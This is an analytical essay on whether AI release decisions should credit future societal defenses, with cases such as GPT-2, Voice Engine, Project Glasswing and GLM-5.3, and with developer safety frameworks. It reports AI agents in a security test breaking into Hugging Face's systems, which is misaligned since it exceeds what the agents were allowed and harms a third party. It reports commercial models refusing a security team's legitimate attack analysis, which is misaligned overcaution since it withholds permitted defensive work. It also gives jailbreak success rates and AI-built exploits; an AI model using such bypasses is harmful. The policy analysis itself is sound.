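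AI can help attackers too. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each one needed careful tuning to its target. By 2026, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, both attack algorithms and human experts could consistently beat the safeguards of leading AI systems. The two findings concern different kinds of model, but they suggest that AI may also speed up adaptive attacks, the stage at which most defenses fail.

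Fewer published failures would not be enough to show that the rates had improved, since a defense might look durable if nobody had tried hard to break it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outside researchers broke more than 50 published defenses in earlier work, but expects fewer such checks on large language models because testing them costs so much.

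Better evidence would come from promises recorded in advance, each with a deadline and a pass mark, including those people would otherwise forget. Independent testers would then attack each defense with current AI tools, at launch and again a year or two later. If five of the next six promises passed all four tests, Laplace's rule would give the following promise a 75% chance of passing based on the new cases alone, or 41% based on old and new cases together. A forecaster would still have to judge how much weight to give the older cases.

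The first new results are due by early February 2027, when the deadlines for Meta and for the EU Code's signatories will both have passed. Both promises mainly test whether the defenses are deployed, so even two successes would show little about how well the defenses work once attackers adapt.

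## How have AI developers counted future defenses in release decisions?

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted a model partly to give other people time to prepare. OpenAI did this with a text generator in 2019 and a voice cloner in 2024, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with a model that finds security flaws. The hypothetical company with the voice-cloning model wanted to release it at once and count on a detector due the following year. Waiting would have given the detector a chance to arrive first.

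### GPT-2 and its detector

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (weights), and withheld the full model (1.5 billion). According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI replaced this policy in May with a "staged release", a series of larger versions leading up to the full model. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

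The delay was mainly for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that it gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits between releases. Detection was part of that work. In May the company published a collection of GPT-2's outputs and a basic detector, and the University of Texas at Austin later studied how well statistical methods could detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Other partners examined whether readers believed GPT-2's text and how terrorists might use the model.

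In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy for real use. Existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. The company considered this too low to rely on the detector alone and wanted to combine it with metadata, human judgment and public education.

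The gap between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is larger than it looks. The table assumes that a detector is equally accurate on AI-written and human text and that 1% of texts are AI-written.

| Accuracy | AI texts caught, per 100,000 texts | Human texts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

To move from the first row to the second, OpenAI would have had to eliminate 98% of detection errors. It did not come close between August and November, and it had already called detection a difficult research problem.

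OpenAI released the full model anyway and gave reasons that did not depend on a good detector. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Other organizations had also built similar models. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2.

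A survey by researchers at Cornell University also made OpenAI more inclined to release the model. On a 10-point scale, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The full model added only 0.19 points, but most of the increase since May had come in August. In a staged release, each version becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every step can look small even when the total change is large.

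OpenAI also said the release would help defenders, because researchers could use the full model to study how to detect its output. But it noted that publishing the detector would help people evade it. The detector also didn't stay useful for long. Dugan and colleagues later found that a detector trained only on GPT-2 output caught 34% of GPT-4's texts.

In nine months, OpenAI learned that detecting generated text was hard, but it did not have enough time to solve the problem. Little misuse of GPT-2 is known, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI did not need to wait for a better detector, because GPT-2's text was less reliable and coherent than that of later models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators improved.

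### Voice Engine and the banks

In spring 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording, but did not release it to the public. According to Biometric Update, the company asked society to prepare for such tools by phasing out voice authentication at banks, educating the public about AI, exploring policies to protect people's voices, and speeding up work on watermarks and other ways to tell real voices from cloned ones.

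Unlike the others, the request to banks did not require better detection. A bank that uses voice authentication records a customer saying a phrase and compares later callers' voices with that "voiceprint". If the bank stops accepting voiceprints, a cloned voice no longer gives access to an account, however realistic it is. Banks already had other ways to check identity, such as passwords and one-time codes, so this defense had passed the first test of a promise, but whether it passed the second depended on the banks.

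In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that "apparently" some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints, according to Banker & Tradesman. He called this "crazy" and added, "AI has fully defeated that." His remark shows only that the phase-out of voiceprints was incomplete, not how many banks had kept them or had dropped them since 2024.

ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) rejected the call for banks to drop voiceprints, describing it as a retreat while threats were growing. ValidSoft sells voice authentication, so it stood to lose business if banks agreed. Banks that drop voiceprints also have to move their customers to another method, which those customers may find less convenient.

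OpenAI could give banks time to prepare by withholding the technology, but only if fraudsters had no comparable tool, and Altman doubted that would last. Fortune (2025) reports Altman's view that withholding the technology does not mean it doesn't exist, and that some bad actor would release it because it is not very difficult to build.

Suppose fraudsters' existing voice-cloning tools can defeat 80% of a bank's voiceprint checks, and Voice Engine could defeat 95%. By withholding Voice Engine, OpenAI keeps the fraudsters' success rate at 80%. The bank can reduce that rate to zero by no longer accepting voiceprints, though fraudsters may then try to steal customers' one-time codes. In this example, most of the protection depends on the bank, and customers remain exposed to existing tools until it stops accepting voiceprints.

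### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the most direct attempt to give defenders time. In April 2026 it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organizations that would use it for defense. The model was good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Such a model can help defenders fix these flaws or attackers exploit them.

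Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders of important infrastructure "a head start". The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

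Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. It does not report how many were fixed. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release.

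The number of flaws found shows that there was a great deal to fix, but it is a poor measure of protection. A flaw remains useful to attackers until someone has written a patch and the people who run the software have installed it. Similarly, Facebook's count of removed posts did not show how much hate speech remained.

The speed of repair also determines how much a longer head start would help. Suppose partners find 5,000 serious flaws a month and can fix 3,000. After six months they have fixed 18,000 and have 12,000 left to fix. After twelve months they have fixed 36,000, but the backlog has grown to 24,000. The extra time makes the software safer, since the flaws they fixed existed before anyone found them. But attackers who then get a similar model can still find many of the unpatched flaws. The partners will clear the backlog only if they fix flaws faster than they find them.

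The program also reached only a small fraction of those expected to need the most advanced tools. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to roughly 200. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. If that number were 200,000, the program would have reached 0.1% of them. The share of software it protected was probably much higher, because many partners maintain code that other organizations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

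Anthropic gave defenders early access to this capability partly so they could fix flaws, but it made general release depend on its own safeguards, not on how many flaws its partners had fixed. It wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone as soon as it could do so safely, which required safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse without blocking legitimate security work. As of June, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards.

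### How long the head start lasted

In the June update, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). It warned that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. In expert-led tests, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

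Five months after Glasswing began, a second company, OpenAI, had a model, Astra, that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI did not compare Astra with Mythos Preview, so the two may not be equally capable. One more company is also fewer than the "many" Anthropic forecast.

OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available soon but to limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitoring might stop some of the remaining 8.5%. A developer can therefore release a powerful model widely while keeping its most dangerous abilities harder to reach, so defenders'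 head start may end gradually.

OpenAI used its delay differently from Anthropic, holding back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The delay followed an incident in which AI agents running an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring. It then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI also wanted defenders to find software flaws before attackers did, but it did not wait for them to finish fixing those flaws.

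### What the written frameworks allow

Developers' written policies set out what a company may count when it assesses a model, but its decisions can differ from them. Among the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google's explicitly uses outside defenses to justify a lower level of protection.

Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of Google's framework in April 2026. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends that companies store the weights with a level of security meant to stop criminals and insiders. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might also want to steal the model, but argues that stronger security would hamper innovation and is probably not warranted, given "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation."

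In this written policy, Google gives credit for future hardening that would come after the theft, without saying when it would happen or how likely it is. For models that could manipulate people on a large scale, Google likewise cites "the viability of social defenses" as a reason against costly security measures. It argues the opposite for some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where defenses are hard to build and stolen weights could do great damage. Even there it recommends the same level of security, because the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

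The credit applies to the security of the weights. It does not change the capability levels at which Google starts to require mitigations, or the review that a model must pass before release. In that review, Google considers how well its own mitigations work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often related harm has occurred. The last factor could indirectly reflect existing outside defenses, but not future ones, which haven't yet prevented any harm. For example, if email filters have kept AI-written fraud rare, the low number of incidents would count in the model's favor.

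Existing defenses can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold, because Google defines its cyber threshold partly by "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model would cause less expected harm if hospitals and power companies had repaired their software. The definition therefore allows the argument that better outside defenses should move a model below the threshold, though Google does not state this.

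OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has no clause that allows outside defenses to reduce a required safeguard. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it is deployed. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. The internal group that reviews releases considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards in place, and the baseline risk from other companies' models.

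Outside defenses have more influence on which risks the framework covers. It sets thresholds for a type of capability only if that capability creates a risk of severe harm that is either immediate or inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". If other people can repair the damage in time, the risk may not qualify. OpenAI also cites "few available societal safeguards" as one reason new biological weapons are so dangerous.

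OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and call for societal solutions comes closest to giving societal defenses a role in the thresholds themselves. The framework's first version had included a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so the company has not stopped assessing this kind of risk altogether.

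OpenAI's guidelines also cover helping to build outside defenses. At the High level for cybersecurity, they include contributing to better defensive policies and tools, and at the Critical level for biology, they include contributing to pandemic preparedness. These contributions do not replace the safeguards on the model.

The terms may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described a system built on the company's own measures: training models to behave as intended, isolating them during research, blocking misuse, and monitoring.

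Anthropic's July 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no clause that credits outside defenses and no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. None of the changes Anthropic lists between early April and July removed a cyber threshold, so the company appears to have restricted Mythos Preview without a written threshold that required it to.

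In its risk reports, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after "our mitigations", which leaves little room to count a defense that someone else may build. It must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If a model helped thousands of organizations repair their software, Anthropic could count the repairs as a major benefit, but not as a safeguard. To address the risk of new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to threats early, in addition to protecting its models.

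All three developers give more explicit weight to what rival companies release than to what defenders might build:

| Framework | Role of outside defenses | Role of rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Can justify lower security for model weights | Can justify lower security and make a release more acceptable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Can affect which risks get thresholds, but cannot reduce a required safeguard | Can reduce required safeguards under certain conditions |
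| Anthropic, July 2026 | No clause | Can help justify going ahead, with extra analysis |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. It may relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

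Google sets no comparable conditions on its credit for automated cyber-defense. It does not require evidence that defenders are making progress, or specify what would happen to the recommended security level if they fell behind. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year and could withdraw the credit then, but anyone who had stolen a model's weights in the meantime would still have them.

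## Should a release threshold give credit for future defenses?

Google's framework already gives some credit for outside defenses that have yet to appear. Supporters point out that a dangerous capability rarely stays with the company that first builds it.

### Why a developer might count on adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. During this time, people can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Toner expects attempts to restrict a fixed level of capability to fail eventually, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and reports that two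 years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Many of the defenses that could be ready by the end of a buffer don't involve AI. Toner suggests training power grid and water system operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they act. Against targeted phishing, for example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), warn employees about suspicious messages (defense), and plant false documents among its real ones so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

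Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access is brittle because one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat it, while defenses spread across society work wherever an attack comes from. Their main precedent is software security. Automated bug-finding tools surpassed human experts years ago. Although anyone could download them, they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

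Withholding a model can also hinder defenders. Commey (2026) describes a case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team asked commercial models to analyze the attackers' commands, but the models refused because the material looked like an attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. Commey argues that restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability, so a small hospital has to wait while a state agency may steal a model or build its own.

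Some defenses may also appear only under pressure. More than a year after OpenAI asked banks to stop accepting voiceprints, some apparently still accepted them. A bank that has lost no money to cloned voices has little reason to inconvenience its customers. If most defenders behave this way, a developer that waits for them to prepare could wait indefinitely.

These arguments give reason to expect some adaptation, but they don't settle whether a developer should lower a risk estimate because of it. Toner wants to preserve the lag before dangerous capabilities become openly available, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give people time to adapt. Both proposals use delay to get defenses built. If a developer gives credit for a future defense, it shortens that delay on the assumption that someone will build the defense anyway.

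### A buffer of months

Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent attacks that cause huge damage. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not the risk of losing control of an AI system.

The best measurements of a buffer come from cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. The leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

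The length of the buffer depends on how it is measured, as the next open-weight model shows. On August 14, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. By that measure, the buffer lasted less than five months. But Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. That matches it with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview,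 so GLM-5.3 may be weaker overall even though it can carry out the same kind of attack.

GLM-5.3's own safeguards added little protection. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. These figures come from Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Even if these figures are off, anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

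Defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 to find flaws much faster, but Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* concludes that they did not speed up repairs to match. Even a finished repair can leave users exposed until it reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out which flaws the fixes addressed and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read files from the computer of anyone who opened it with an unpatched browser. A developer that counted each flaw as fixed when the patch was written would have taken credit for a defense that did not yet protect users and had made the flaw easier to exploit.

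Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender finishes deploying protection before attackers obtain a similar model and before the planned public release:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to deploy (μ = 0.5), attackers take an average of three months to obtain a substitute (λ = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The chance of success is about 11%. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise it, since attackers will usually have their substitute within the first year. If defenders deployed twice as fast, the chance would rise to about 20%. The length of a head start is therefore a poor guide to protection unless someone also measures how quickly defenders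 can use it.

What happened after GLM-5.3's release is still in dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. A burst of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert answers mostly no, but less confidently. Lambert still expects people to muddle through and takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, but no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. This is some evidence that pressure produces defenses, and also that people bear a burden while those defenses are being built.

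### Who takes the credit and who carries the risk

Expected defenses often fail to arrive, and some of the least successful are among those a developer would be most tempted to count. Bernardi and colleagues include AI content detectors and provenance labels among their examples of defenses against election manipulation. Both exist, but neither has given voters dependable protection.

A developer that takes credit for a future defense usually doesn't control that defense. While it withholds the model, it has a commercial reason to help the organizations that do and to press them to act, because every month of delay costs it revenue. Credit given in advance removes that reason by letting it release the model early. The developer then receives the income from the early release, while other people bear the losses if the defense never comes.

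Those losses also fall unevenly. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that the organizations left furthest behind are hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems but underinvest in security and struggle to hire specialists. Giving them access to a model does little unless someone uses the model to build tools they can run and sends engineers to install them. Security companies have little incentive to do this for small, fragmented groups of customers. Ee and Kraprayoon also note that the initial members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing were mostly large US firms.

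Protection is likely to reach poorer countries last. Many defenses depend on things a government can't buy quickly, such as trained responders, reliable health services and trusted institutions. Copying software is easier, but someone still has to run it. Average protection across rich countries could therefore justify a release that leaves a poorer country with all the new risk. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could help a country gain more from AI than faster rivals do, but sets aside how the benefits and costs are shared within a country. People deciding on a release can't ignore how these are shared if those harmed are not those who benefit.

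Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They still prefer investment in resilience to strict control of models, because they think restrictions can provide only a few months of delay. But a short delay is compatible with such investment, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run. The weak record on investment is a reason to spend more on defense, and it gives little reason to assume in a release estimate that the money has already been spent.

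### How much credit would a future defense earn?

A simple formula shows how quickly credit shrinks. It is this reference's own illustration, not a method that developers use:

remaining harm = H × (1 − p × c × e).

H is the expected harm without the defense, p is the chance that the defense arrives in time, c is the share of targets it then covers, and e is the share of harm it prevents at those targets after attackers adapt.

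Suppose a defense has a 30% chance of arriving in time (p), would cover half of the targets (c), and would prevent 80% of harm wherever people use it (e). Then p × c × e = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, so expected harm falls by 12%, not 80%.

For the hypothetical company with the voice-cloning model, H is $25 million a year and the release threshold is $20 million. The carriers' detector lowers the estimate only to $22 million, still above the threshold, so the company does not release the model. For the company to release it, p would have to be at least 50%.

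The formula applies only from the date the defense is due, so harm before then counts in full. If the company assesses three years of use and the detector is due after the first, expected thefts are $25 million in the first year and $22 million in each of the next two. The total is $69 million instead of $75 million, a reduction of 8%.

Attackers can also weaken a defense with partial coverage by switching to unprotected targets. Suppose the detector arrives, protects half of all customers, and would prevent 40% of thefts if fraudsters didn't change targets. If they redirect half of the blocked attempts to unprotected customers and succeed, the reduction is 20%, and the credit with p = 0.3 falls from 12% to 6%.

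Multiplying three averages can also mislead when the factors are correlated. Imagine that carriers are equally likely to be cooperative or reluctant:

| Carriers | p | c | e | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Reluctant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Average of the two reductions | | | | 18.7% |
| Product of the average factors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12% |

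Here the simple product underestimates the average benefit, but there is still an even chance of getting almost no benefit. The correlation can also be negative. A detector that carriers rush out may arrive on time but be easy to evade, which makes the product too optimistic. Forecasters can avoid these errors by estimating c only for cases in which the defense arrives, and e only for the targets it would then cover.

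They also need to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The earlier estimate of about 18% counted only promised defenses that held up after attackers adapted, so it already includes much of what e measures. The deployment estimate of 27% to 73% is closer to what p means.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI risk lack a sound basis, because there is no useful set of similar past events and no precise model to calculate them from. This is a serious objection to estimating H when the harm is an unprecedented catastrophe. It has less force against estimating p, since promised defenses have a track record, though a short one. The formula is most useful for exposing assumptions so that other people can question them. For example, a developer that claims 60% credit must believe that p, c and e average about 84% each.

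### Three rules for the same release

A developer could treat future defenses in at least three ways. Under a no-credit rule, defenses missing at the first assessment never lower the estimate. Under discounted credit, the developer applies something like the formula above and updates it as news arrives. Under measured credit, a future defense counts only after someone has tested it in place, and only for as much as the test shows.

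The table applies each rule to the voice-cloning model. If the detector arrives and works as hoped, it prevents 40% of thefts. The last two columns count only thefts committed with this model, since fraudsters may have other tools.

| Rule | Estimate today | Decision today | Yearly thefts if the detector never arrives | Yearly thefts once it works as hoped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $25 million | Withhold | None | None, because the model stays withheld |
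| Discounted credit, p = 0.3 | $22 million | Withhold | None | $15 million, after a new assessment |
| Discounted credit, p = 0.6 | $19 million | Release | $25 million | $15 million |
| Measured credit | $25 million | Withhold | None | $15 million, after a test |

Discounted and measured credit lead to the same decision unless the discounted credit is large enough to allow an early release. A 12% credit can do that only if the harm before credit is at most about 14% above the threshold. Honest discounting therefore changes few decisions, but an inflated p can change many, and nobody can check p when the decision is made.

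The no-credit rule is the hardest to manipulate, but it doesn't count real improvements. Even if the detector worked, the company would keep withholding a model that met its own threshold, and honest users would lose the benefits.

A release threshold can give measured credit for a defense only if someone can measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its ability to respond to an attack, and its longer-term preparation. The indicators include how quickly people install patches and how many medical supplies are in storage. A trial on Australia found useful data on health emergencies but no cybersecurity index with enough detail. It also had no baseline for how much resilience is enough. Country indicators can reveal an obvious gap, but they can't supply the c and e of a particular defense.

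A developer that withholds a model can run that more specific test before criminals do, by giving the model to hired attackers and seeing whether they get past the detector on real phone lines.

Measured credit also gives defenders a target. Commey recommends tying a release that starts with defenders to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, and reopening the decision if promised protections don't arrive or a comparable foreign model appears. A developer could publish the coverage it wants and help pay for it, which would put some pressure on defenders without an attack. But nobody would have to respond, and if defenders did nothing, the rule would in practice give no credit.

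### Hosted models, open weights and catastrophic harms

The choice between these rules depends most on whether a developer can correct a mistake, as it can with a hosted model. Suppose the company uses p = 0.6, releases the voice model as a hosted service, and commits to withdrawing it after a year if the detector has not arrived. If the forecast is wrong, thefts reach $25 million, $5 million over the threshold, and then stop. Discounted credit is defensible here if it has an expiry date, the harm is mostly money that someone can repay, and the company is willing to withdraw a product that customers have come to depend on. Measured credit avoids the problem of withdrawal because access widens only as protection does.

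If the company publishes the weights instead, the same mistake costs $125 million over five years, and the company can't stop the losses. Measured credit suits this case better than discounted credit, but the test needs a wide margin because users can later modify the model and the defense has to hold for as long as copies circulate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar principle, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

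The argument that capabilities spread anyway is also strongest for open weights. If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding another one protects few people and may deprive defenders of a tool. That is a reason to lower H, the harm the release would add, but it isn't evidence about p, c or e. A developer that mixes these up could count a rival's dangerous release as protection. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after judging them not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, a standard that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls a moving target. Under such a standard, as with GPT-2's staged release, many small steps can add up to a large change.

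Commey's simulations give some support to open release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing open weights with safeguards produced the best result in 43.6%, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and releasing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares count combinations of assumptions and are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping control rose to 32.3%, nearly level with safeguarded open weights. The results also depend on how heavily the analyst penalizes a release that nobody can undo.

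An average is a poor guide for catastrophic harms. Suppose a model adds a 1% yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill a million people. Expected deaths are 10,000 a year, and a 12% credit lowers them to 8,800. But the defense has a 70% chance of not arriving in time, in which case it saves nobody. Discounted credit is tolerable for fraud because of compensation and later improvements, but neither can help people who have died.

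Partial coverage may also provide far less protection against a determined attacker. If half of the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, c is nominally 0.5, but an attacker can order from a company that doesn't. The defense therefore has to cover nearly every supplier before it earns much credit. Testers can partly measure this coverage by placing harmless orders that should trigger an alarm. They can't test a country's response to an epidemic in the same way, so some uncertainty will remain even under measured credit, and the developer has to allow for it in the threshold.

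Measurement has to cover potential victims as well as the developer's customers. Even if a company offers a hosted model only in countries with strong defenses, a user could attack a hospital in a country with weak ones. For harms that cross borders easily, c has to include the least protected places, even if the company sells nothing there.
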